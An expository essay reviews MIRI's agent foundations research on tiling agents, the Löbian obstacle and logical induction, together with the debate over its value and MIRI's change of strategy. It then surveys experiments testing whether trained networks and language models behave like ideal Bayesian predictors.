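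The original agent cannot predict every action its successor will take, because the successor is supposed to be more capable. Someone who could predict every move Stockfish makes could play as well as Stockfish. The original therefore needs a general argument about how the successor chooses its actions. MIRI's researchers looked for the simplest case that was still difficult and settled on agents that reason by formal proof.

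Suppose agent A wants to build agent B. Both use the same set of axioms, T, and each takes an action only after proving from T that the action is safe. A might reason as follows:

1. B will take an action only if B has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever B does will be safe.

A can prove the first step by examining B's program. But A also has to prove the second step from T, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if T already proves X.

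Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose such a set of axioms, T, proves "if T proves X, then X is true" for some statement X, and add "X is false" to the axioms. The larger set proves that T does not prove X. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "X is false" causes a contradiction only if T proves X. By Gödel's result, the larger set must therefore be inconsistent, so T proves X.

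A can therefore trust B's proof that an action is safe only if A can prove the same thing itself, which requires knowing what the action is. If A accepted the second step for every statement, including 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1.

MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. Knowing that B has a proof of safety does not let A conclude that B's action is safe. This is why it doesn't help for A to say, as a reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested, that B will never act without such a proof and will build only successors with the same restriction.

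A can trust an agent with weaker axioms. If A has an extra axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. With 100 extra axioms of this kind, each stating that whatever can be proved from the axioms below it is true, A can start a line of 100 successors. Each successor can prove less than the one before, whereas a machine that improves itself should produce more capable successors. The last in the line cannot approve any successor of its own kind.

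Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs that can read each other's code play the cooperation game described earlier, in which both do better if both cooperate. Each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, both cooperate. They can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will. By Löb's theorem, that is enough to prove that they do.

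The original version of this result allowed the programs to search for proofs without limit. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper in which Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. He showed that the programs still cooperate even when their search is limited to a long but finite length, so the ideal result survives a limit on computation.

### Logical induction

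An agent that reasons only by proof cannot be 90% sure of a mathematical claim. Neither can a standard Bayesian agent, which is assumed to be logically omniscient and is therefore certain of every theorem. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and his colleagues proposed a replacement for this assumption.

"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 0.10. Each day the market sets its prices, computer programs trade at those prices, and a theorem-prover settles a few more claims.

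The market satisfies the criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. A trader runs in polynomial time if the time it takes on day n is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n³. A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds some fixed amount.

For example, suppose the market keeps charging 15 cents for shares that pay a dollar if some extremely distant digit of π is a 7. If no quick program can find a pattern in these digits, about one share in ten will pay out. A trader that sells these shares will make an average of 5 cents on each, and its profits will grow without limit. A market that nobody can exploit in this way must eventually lower its price to about 10 cents, even though it hasn't calculated the digits.

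Garrabrant and colleagues prove that several other good properties follow from this one criterion. The price of each claim eventually settles, and the final prices obey the rules of probability. If a quick program can list a series of theorems, the market learns to price the nth theorem close to $1 by day n, even if the prover would take far longer to reach it. The market also learns to price close to $1 the claim that the prover will not derive a contradiction within any specified length of time, however long.

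The criterion is weaker than the one in a Dutch book argument, because a logical inductor can lose a finite amount to a quick trader and an unlimited amount to a slow one. This allows a computable procedure to meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues give one that considers more possible traders each day, caps their losses, combines them into a single trader and searches for prices at which that trader gains almost nothing.

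The search uses brute force, so it is impractically slow, and better programming could not remove all of the delay. The claim "today's price for this claim is below 50 cents" illustrates why. Traders' orders must normally change smoothly with the price, so traders cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. But a trader that could calculate the price in advance would know whether to buy or sell, and would make at least 50 cents a share whenever it traded. A market that is safe from every polynomial-time trader must therefore take longer than polynomial time to run.

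The guarantees also apply only in the long run. The price of the claims about π approaches 10 cents, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how many days this takes. A logical inductor could therefore be badly wrong about every question people ever ask it. An agent that eventually learns what quick programs can detect is still much more plausible than one that knows every theorem from the start, but the guarantees are of little use to a designer with a fixed amount of computing time.

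### Two ways to go wrong

MIRI's researchers warned, among other things, that a theorist using their method may simplify away the confusing part of a problem. In the tiling problem, for instance, she could assume that an agent can simulate its successor exactly and check the results. This assumption leaves almost nothing to solve, but an agent must be larger than any agent it simulates in full, so each successor would have to be smaller than the last. In response, the researchers added the requirement that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions.

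A theorist may also hide the confusing part in a term that she never specifies. AIXI's formula valued the robot's short cut past the magnet at 11 points, when the damage to its memory would reduce the true value to 6. She could correct the formula like this:

Value = expected reward + R

R stands for the effects of an action on the robot's own hardware. If someone supplies R = −5, the formula gives the right answer. But nobody has explained how to calculate R, even with unlimited computing power, so she has only named the problem. The researchers say a common sign of either mistake is that the paper was too easy to write.

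The researchers also acknowledged a more ordinary danger, that errors may go unnoticed because nobody can test a program that needs unlimited computing power. Work on tiling agents took place entirely on paper for about nine years. They also accepted that the Löbian obstacle might come from using formal proof, and might not affect agents that reason with probabilities.

### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo begins his wider objection to this kind of research by comparing momentum with biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact results about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but nobody can write a short equation for the fitness of a particular gull, because it depends on the gull's genes, body and surroundings. Ngo calls the view that rationality is more like momentum than fitness "realism about rationality". People who hold this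 view find it natural to think that there is one ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no harm.

Ngo later decided that the disagreement was about limits. MIRI's researchers often studied what happens as intelligence approaches perfection, much as Einstein thought about speeds approaching that of light. But some ideas, such as evolutionary fitness, are hard to make sense of at the limit. A biologist would learn very little about real gulls by imagining one that lived forever and had endless chicks. If perfect rationality is like perfect fitness, a theory of it may not describe even a very intelligent machine.

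Demski replied that he also expected rationality to be more like fitness than momentum, but that this was no reason to give up on a theory. Biologists have built a good deal on fitness, including an explanation of why animals help their relatives. Suppose that 10% of the bacteria in a dish carry a certain gene, and that each leaves 1.1 descendants for every one that the others leave. The gene's share of the next generation is:

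(0.10 × 1.1) / (0.10 × 1.1 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 10.9%

This equation is simple and useful, but somebody has to measure the 1.1 by counting bacteria. Similarly, expected utility theory takes an agent's utilities as given.

Another defender of the theory compared minds to coastlines. There can be a fairly simple theory of what coastlines planets can have, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. In the same way, a theory of intelligence could describe the range of possible minds without describing any one mind in detail.

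A sceptic answered that the best methods may not be simple. The ordinary way of multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers takes about a billion multiplications. A more complicated method takes roughly a quarter as many, and methods that are faster still in theory are even more complicated. The defender accepted that intelligence might be like this, but thought a theory could still explain how performance depends on complexity.

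Another sceptic asked how much anyone can build on an imprecise theory. Programmers can build a search engine many layers above logic gates because each layer almost always works. If each layer worked only 99% of the time, a hundred layers would all work only about 37% of the time. Natural selection explains why overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria, but that conclusion is only one step from the theory. Someone who wants to know how an antidepressant works would do better to study animals that have taken it than to reason from natural selection. MIRI's theories were also many steps away from any trained network.

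Demski agreed that this was a real point of disagreement. He thought engineers might well build powerful AI without understanding it, but that they could not be confident it was safe. In computer security, he said, a good argument doesn't need an exact model of the attacker, only a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true. The sceptic replied that these assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. This is a serious difficulty for research on proof-based agents, because a trained network has no list of axioms to examine.

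### Orbits, fuel and the 2016 review

The rocket analogy also leaves out most of the work of reaching the Moon. People landed there 282 years after the *Principia*. In the early 1900s Konstantin Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid fuels, and chemists then spent decades looking for fuels powerful enough to lift a rocket but stable enough not to explode on the ground. Industry couldn't produce titanium in quantity before the 1930s. Parts of the later space shuttle had to withstand temperatures from −155°C to 1,650°C.

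Beth could accept all of this, since a rocket that nobody could aim would not reach the Moon, whatever its fuel. But it is a reason not to do all the theory first. Much of the chemistry and metallurgy came from people who had no interest in space travel, and the detailed theory of spacecraft orbits developed largely from the 1930s, alongside the rockets. Someone planning a trip to the Moon in 1800 might have guessed that better chemistry would help, but could not have said which kind of chemistry was needed.

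In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked how much MIRI's theory was likely to help. MIRI chose five recent results for review, four of them about uncertainty in mathematics. Four technical advisers and eight academics took part in the reviews, but the academics did not see the logical induction result because it was still confidential. One staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance to safety.

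The reviewers found most of the work non-trivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 instead.

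This is the most thorough outside assessment of the programme, but Open Philanthropy was unsure of it. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence about its progress, though stronger evidence about how hard the work was to use. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $3.75 million over three years, though it noted its earlier reservations.

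### How MIRI judged its own work

Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, divides the institute's history roughly like this:

| Years | MIRI's main work |
|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Trying to bring about AI more intelligent than people as quickly as possible |
| 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with threats to human survival and with better reasoning |
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations |
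| 2017–2020 | New research directions with much more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for more promising plans |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

MIRI's harshest judgement was of the research directions that began in 2017, not of agent foundations. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then the executive director, as saying that this research had "largely failed". It also reports limited progress and says that research leaders were shifting much of their attention to finding better directions.

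The work MIRI found most interesting that year was theoretical. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent and its environment without fixing the boundary between them in advance. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of agents that may have no exactly true hypothesis about the world. Both address idealisations that AIXI depends on.

MIRI's leaders were not satisfied with agent foundations either. MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment "in time" and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development.

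Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the Agent Foundations team as part of this change. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), an employee said that the leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in the research to keep supporting it, though he thought the research did more good than harm. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), another employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The same employee thought that a separate research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

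### Tiling without proof

Several former MIRI members sought money through a new network called AFFINE, but it received relatively little, according to the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*. Researchers were still applying for funding separately. Other theorists have used MIRI's earlier results. For example, two of the 2025 attempts to put AIXI inside its world are based on reflective oracles.

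*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the tiling problem with agents that maximise expected utility and don't have to prove that their actions are safe. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can, for example, be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without proving that they are all true. Armstrong did not show that these agents would tile, and *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic conditions under which they do.

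By Earman's test, part of the original difficulty came from the idealisation. Getting from Armstrong's observation to these results took twelve years, and critics of the ideal-first order can fairly count much of the work on the Löbian obstacle as a detour. But that work also produced a clear question about how an agent can have good reason to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, and the question doesn't depend on formal proof.

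The new results assume that the agent knows which choice it will later judge best, which is itself an idealisation. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of research notes on the paper, replaces this assumption with a limit on the agent's error. If the error is at most ε, no change to itself can look better to the agent than staying the same by more than ε. For instance, if the error is at most 0.5 points, an agent that expects 10 points from staying the same will never expect more than 10.5 from rewriting itself. The error does not grow during the argument, much like a well-behaved small parameter in astronomy. But the agent might still rewrite itself for an imaginary gain of 0.4 points, so the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and the notes do not guarantee that it will.

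A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about the tiling research, wondered whether the Löbian obstacle was worth the extra difficulty. The reader preferred to study a system that can become very powerful while some part of its learning method stays fixed. Much of the tiling problem would not arise for such a system.

### Shortage of time or a bad method

MIRI's leaders say they changed strategy mainly because time was short. In autumn 2023, a poll of most MIRI researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. That would be 2032, four years before the end of the 20-year period that Open Philanthropy's advisers had considered. The programme was also small. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, and the larger grant it did not get would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI's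 failure to finish the theory under these conditions doesn't show that the theory was impossible.

But lack of time was probably not the only problem. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people should find ways to enhance their intelligence before attempting alignment. Their view rests on how hard they think the problem is, so a few extra years would not resolve their concern. MIRI had also moved its main effort away from agent foundations by 2017, well before GPT-4's launch made some of its staff more pessimistic.

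The decision to part with the team is more revealing, because it suggests that MIRI's leaders doubted the research itself. MIRI was campaigning for a long halt to advanced AI development, and one reader of its newsletter objected that the point of a halt is to use the extra time for something. If the theory had lacked only time, MIRI would have had a good reason to keep a few people working on it in case the campaign succeeded. The employee's remark about hope also suggests that the leaders had doubts, although there were practical arguments for a separation, since an independent group could set its own agenda and raise its own money.

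The programme ran out of time, which also counts against the claim that solving the ideal case first saves effort, unless the alternatives would have taken longer. MIRI also tried a more engineering-heavy approach, which its leaders said did no better. That approach is a poor comparison, though, because MIRI kept much of the work private and was still looking for new foundations rather than starting from the networks that other people were training.

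## Trained networks compared with Bayesian predictors

MIRI's researchers started from ideal agents, but others have started from trained networks. They train a network on tasks simple enough that they can calculate the ideal Bayesian predictions, and measure how far the network's predictions differ from these. The match is often very close, but how close depends on how many different tasks the training includes and on what counts as the ideal.

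### Why training might produce a Bayesian

Developers usually train predictive networks with log loss. If a network gives probability q to what comes next, its loss is −ln q, which is about 0.11 when q is 0.9 and about 2.30 when q is 0.1. Language models get their basic training this way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose each training sequence comes from a new coin, and that the coins' chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Take all the sequences that begin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, and call the fraction that continue with another head p. If the network gives heads a probability of q after such a start, its average loss on the next toss is:

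L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The same holds for every other possible start. The predictor with the lowest average loss is therefore the one that always gives the true probability of what comes next, given what it has seen. To calculate that probability, you weight each task by how well it fits the past, which is Bayes' rule:

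P(next | past) = Σ P(next | task, past) × P(task | past), summed over tasks

For the evenly spread coins, this is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). After 7 heads in 10 tosses it gives 8/12, or about 0.67. This is lower than 7/10 because most of the coins that produce seven heads have a probability of heads below 0.7 and landed heads more often than expected.

This argument doesn't require anyone to program Bayes' rule into the network. The prior comes from the training tasks, so a researcher can't adjust it after seeing the results. But the argument does require that the network can represent the ideal predictor, that training finds it, and that the network later meets the same kinds of task. It also does little to rule out small errors. A network that gave heads 0.70 instead of 0.67 would raise its average loss on that toss from 0.6365 to 0.6391, an increase of 0.4%, so training would only weakly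 correct the error.

### Small networks with a memory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested an argument of this kind that Pedro Ortega and others had published the year before. They used meta-learning, training a network on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. They chose fourteen tasks for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour exactly. Ten were prediction tasks, including the coin above, and four involved choosing between two levers with unknown payoffs.

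The networks were LSTMs, which carry a memory from each step to the next. The researchers trained ten on each task, in episodes of 20 steps. On every task, the trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the ideal. Networks that started from different random settings converged on the same behaviour. In the plotted examples, the match continued for ten steps beyond the training length. Networks that could see only the last few steps did much worse, as you would expect of networks that cannot implement the ideal predictor.

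Two predictors can give the same answers but reach them differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared their internal states. An ideal coin predictor needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained another network to translate the LSTM's memory into those counts, and the translated counts gave the same predictions. Translating the counts into the LSTM's memory worked less well. The researchers suspect this is because heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the ideal predictor in the same state but can leave the LSTM in two different ones. Training doesn't penalise a network for storing more than it needs.

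The internal match is weaker evidence than the match in behaviour. On the lever tasks, the researchers could often translate an untrained network's memory about as accurately as a trained one's, probably because a large random network retains nearly all the information it receives.

The Bayesian behaviour also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that produce agents sensitive to risk or to their own lack of knowledge. An ideal expected-reward maximiser is indifferent to both. So these experiments support a claim about what one kind of training produces, and give no reason to think that networks tend to become Bayesian under any training.

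### Beliefs inside a transformer

Transformers don't carry a memory forward in the same way, so it is less obvious where they would keep anything like a belief. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues worked out what an ideal predictor would have to track and then looked for it in transformers.

One of their illustrations is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle:

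| Digits seen so far | Next digit is the fixed 0 | Next digit is the fixed 1 | Next digit is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The middle three columns show the observer's belief state. The top and bottom rows give the same prediction for the next digit but have different belief states. If the next digit is a 0, an observer who had seen 1, 0 can be certain that a 1 will follow, while an observer who had seen nothing before the 0 gives that 1 a probability of only 2/3. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose information that it needs one step later.

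For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences built from three letters, generated by a process with three hidden states. The ideal belief is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, which you can plot as a point in a triangle. The theory predicts that the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. At the last layer, the transformer represents its input as 64 numbers. The researchers looked for weighted sums of these numbers that reproduced the three probabilities, and the plotted results closely resembled the predicted fractal.

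With 64 numbers to combine, a researcher might find almost any shape, so the controls are important. Weights fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the fractal collapsed to a blob in the centre. The fractal also appeared gradually during training.

A second process had 36 possible belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next digit. The researchers found the beliefs only when they combined the numbers from all the transformer's layers. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-digit predictions. So the transformer had kept distinctions between belief states that gave the same next-digit prediction.

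Shai and colleagues showed that the transformer contains information about these beliefs in a simple form, but they did not test whether it updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule. That form is not inevitable, since somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs this way.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

In 2020 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning, and nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to do it. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it continues with "Polish".

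*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in-context learning follows from learning to predict ordinary documents. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality and then an occupation, so a model that predicts well has to infer early on that the text is a biography. It can use the same ability to infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

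A prompt doesn't look like a real document. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor still finds the right concept, given enough examples, if each example provides more evidence for the concept than the unnatural join between examples takes away. Suppose each example is three times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, but each join is half as likely under the right concept. The odds in favour of the right concept then grow by a factor of 1.5 with each example, or about 58-fold after ten. If each join were a quarter as likely, the odds would shrink by a quarter with each example and the predictor would settle on the wrong concept.

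The proof assumes a model that fits its training data exactly. To test real networks, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial documents, about ten million tokens, from five concepts. They trained transformers based on GPT-2, as well as LSTMs, and tested them on prompts containing up to 64 examples. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Transformers did not learn from the prompts when they were trained on only one concept, or when they were trained on all five but tested on concepts absent from their training.

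The networks also differed in a way that the theory does not explain. These are the results for the smallest vocabulary, with 64 examples of ten tokens each:

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM predicted documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but did much better on prompts. This is possible because prompts are so unlike the training documents that they contribute almost nothing to the training loss. The derivation from log loss applies to sequences that are common in training, and two networks can predict those equally well but differ on all other sequences.

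Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples could change a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and GPT-3 has a similar weakness. This sensitivity looks unlike Bayesian prediction, but even an ideal predictor of the transformers' training documents would be somewhat sensitive to order, because order matters in those documents.

### When a network stops matching its training set

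In the coin example, the supply of coins was unlimited. Suppose instead that the training set contains only two coins, one that lands heads 40% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. This changes the Bayesian prediction. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the predictor assigns a probability of about 83% to the 80% coin and gives the next toss a 0.73 probability of heads. If the tosses come from a fair coin, the probability it assigns to the 40% coin will approach 1 as the tosses accumulate. The predictor has the lowest possible training loss, but it cannot learn the bias of a coin that was not in the training set.

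*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether transformers behave like this. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The transformer sees up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight numbers and their weighted sum with some noise added, and learns to predict the sums. The researchers used squared error instead of log loss, but the best prediction is still a Bayesian average. They drew the weights for each task from a bell curve and varied the number of training tasks. They then compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One has a prior limited to the training tasks, and the other, known as ridge regression, has a prior over every task the bell curve could produce.

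With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the ideal predictor for its training set and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved away from that ideal and towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks made the transformer specialise in them, but above it, more training made the transformer more like ridge regression. This happened even though specialising would have reduced its training loss and it had by then seen each task almost 4,000 times.

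Raventós and colleagues tested three mundane explanations and found evidence against each. The first was that the transformer needed more training, but training a smaller one four times as long left its threshold unchanged. The second was that it had stored the training tasks in a blurred form, but it did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the specialised ideal, even with the best amount of blurring. The third was that transformers drift towards ridge regression whatever the data, but when the researchers drew the tasks from a distribution with a different shape, the transformer approached the ideal for that distribution instead.

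The study's title calls this learning "non-Bayesian", which is true if the prior is the training set. With the bell curve as the prior, the transformer was close to Bayesian. The researchers fixed both priors before training began, so the comparison avoids the flexibility that makes it hard to test whether people are Bayesian. Still, the derivation from log loss predicts only the specialised answer, because the bell curve appears in the training data only through the tasks drawn from it.

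The result also complicates the idea of approaching an ideal by degrees. If the ideal is the predictor with the lowest training loss, a more powerful network should come closer to it. Raventós and colleagues found some sign of this, since making their smaller transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks at which it stopped specialising. But that ideal predictor predicts 40% for a fair coin, and the network's useful ability to learn new tasks depended on falling short of it.

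### Accuracy against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to explain why a network would learn a less accurate predictor. They trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of problem: regression like that of Raventós and colleagues, sorting items into two classes, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns, a version of the coin problem with more than two outcomes. On all three, the transformers' predictions were usually close to those of one of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior that covers only the tasks in the training set, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole range they came from.

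The number of tasks and the length of training both affected whether a transformer resembled the memorising or the generalising predictor. With more tasks, it moved from memorising to generalising. With a moderate number of tasks, it generalised early in training but later went back to memorising and lost its ability to handle new tasks.

Their explanation is that training balances accuracy against complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Early in training there isn't enough evidence to justify that complexity, but later there may be. In a simplified example with invented numbers, memorising 100 tasks carries a penalty of 20 units and improves the fit by 0.002 units per training sequence, so memorising becomes worthwhile after 10,000 sequences. With 200 tasks, the penalty might double to 40 units, while the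 improvement might halve to 0.001, because a larger set of tasks represents the whole range better and leaves less to gain from memorising it. The change would then come after 40,000 sequences, four times as many.

Wurgaft and colleagues derived a formula for the transformer's predictions from assumptions of this kind. It treats those predictions as a mixture of the two predictors, in proportions that change gradually during training. The researchers fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers on some combinations of number of tasks and training time. They report that it then predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly on other combinations, without using any information about the transformers' weights. It also predicted that the time before a transformer returns to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments confirmed this.

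This work applies resource-rational analysis to networks. Noah Goodman, one of its authors, also worked on the theory that people decide by drawing a few mental samples. It has the same weakness as other resource-rational analyses, because a complexity penalty can be used to excuse many departures from the ideal. But the formula uses only three numbers, and it did predict results in new conditions.

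It also suggests that, above the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, their transformers might return to memorising if trained for much longer. The researchers argue against this, partly because the time at which a transformer came closest to ridge regression followed a regular pattern up to about 1,000 tasks and then broke from it, but no experiment of finite length can rule it out.

Treating a network as a mixture of two separate predictors may oversimplify it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task that a transformer could solve either from its weights or from its prompt. In-context learning appeared and then faded, as in the other studies, but a hybrid that used both weights and prompt replaced it. The two strategies also shared some of the transformer's internal components, and at times the development of one helped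 the other. A formula that mixes two finished predictors might fit the outputs of such a network but describe its workings badly.

### A test for large language models

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text, so nobody can calculate its ideal predictions and compare them with its actual ones. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the models with a method that doesn't require knowing the prior.

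After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 8/12. If the next toss is heads, this rises to 9/13, and if it is tails, it falls to 8/13. The predictor expects heads with probability 8/12, so on average its next prediction will be:

8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 104/156 = 8/12

The average next prediction, weighted by the current probabilities of heads and tails, equals the present prediction. This is called the martingale property, and every Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant has it, whatever the prior. A predictor that currently gives heads a probability of 2/3 but reacts too strongly to a head might move to 0.75 after heads and 0.60 after tails. Its average next prediction would then be 0.70, so it could change its forecast just by imagining another toss.

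Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that is halfway through a 100-patient drug trial and asks a language model to fill in the other 50 results. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecast for one patient can depend on whether it has already generated results for others, even though those generated results contain no new information.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. They gave each model 50 coin tosses, had it generate more, and compared the averages with those of an ideal Bayesian. With 25 further tosses, most models passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, they failed more often. When the researchers replaced the coins with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the ideal under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4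 both failed on a task written in words about patients with a symptom and a disease.

A poor predictor can also pass the test, since a model that gives heads a 50% chance whatever it sees has the martingale property. The researchers therefore measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came fairly close to the ideal rate. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 were slower, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses.

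Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian. Choosing another prior wouldn't save the hypothesis, because after 50 tosses all reasonable priors lead to nearly the same results. But the failures over long runs are weak evidence against the claim that the models are approximately Bayesian. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong on each toss would go wrong at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100. The researchers recognise this, so they rely mostly on shorter runs.

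A model can also fail the test and still be Bayesian if it doesn't assume that order is irrelevant. For example, when the machine that prints 0, 1 and a random digit is about to print the random digit, an observer who knows this gives 0 a probability of 50% for that digit and 100% for the one after. These predictions are correct, but they break the martingale property. Order matters in nearly all the text that language models learn from, so a model may also expect some pattern in a list of coin tosses. That would still be a fault for the drug company, which knows that the order of its patients is irrelevant.

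### What the ideal contributed

The Bayesian ideal has been most impressive where researchers used it to predict a result before testing for it. Ortega and colleagues predicted that meta-trained networks would behave like Bayesian agents before Mikulik and colleagues compared the two in detail. Shai and colleagues could calculate their fractal before they looked for it. It is hard to see how anyone would have found it otherwise, because someone who had studied only the 64 numbers would have had no reason to combine them in that way.

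Raventós and colleagues used the ideal mainly as a benchmark. It gave the lowest training loss that any network could reach, so they knew that their transformers were falling short of it and that the shortfall came with better performance on new tasks. Measured by performance alone, the change would have looked like ordinary improvement. Astronomers had learned from departures from simple orbits in much the same way. Like them, Wurgaft and colleagues explained the departure by something the ideal had left out, in this case a penalty for complexity. But astronomers could check a proposed planet by its other effects, while the evidence for the complexity explanation is still mostly that it predicts the outputs of the same kind of network.

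In-context learning is a less favourable case for starting with ideal agents. Engineers found it in GPT-3 before Xie and colleagues explained it as Bayesian inference. Experiments supported the theory's later predictions about the effects of longer examples and missing concepts, but only in data that the researchers had built to fit the theory's assumptions.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to large language models. The processes that Shai and colleagues studied had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. They point out that a full set of beliefs about the source of real text would not fit into a model's internal representation, so the model would have to compress it, and nobody knows what it would discard. Raventós and colleagues' threshold is a number of tasks, and it is unclear how to count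 the tasks in a collection of web pages. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tries to address this uncertainty with a Bayesian model of in-context learning at practical scale. The Bayesian model also covers activation steering, in which researchers change a language model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity.

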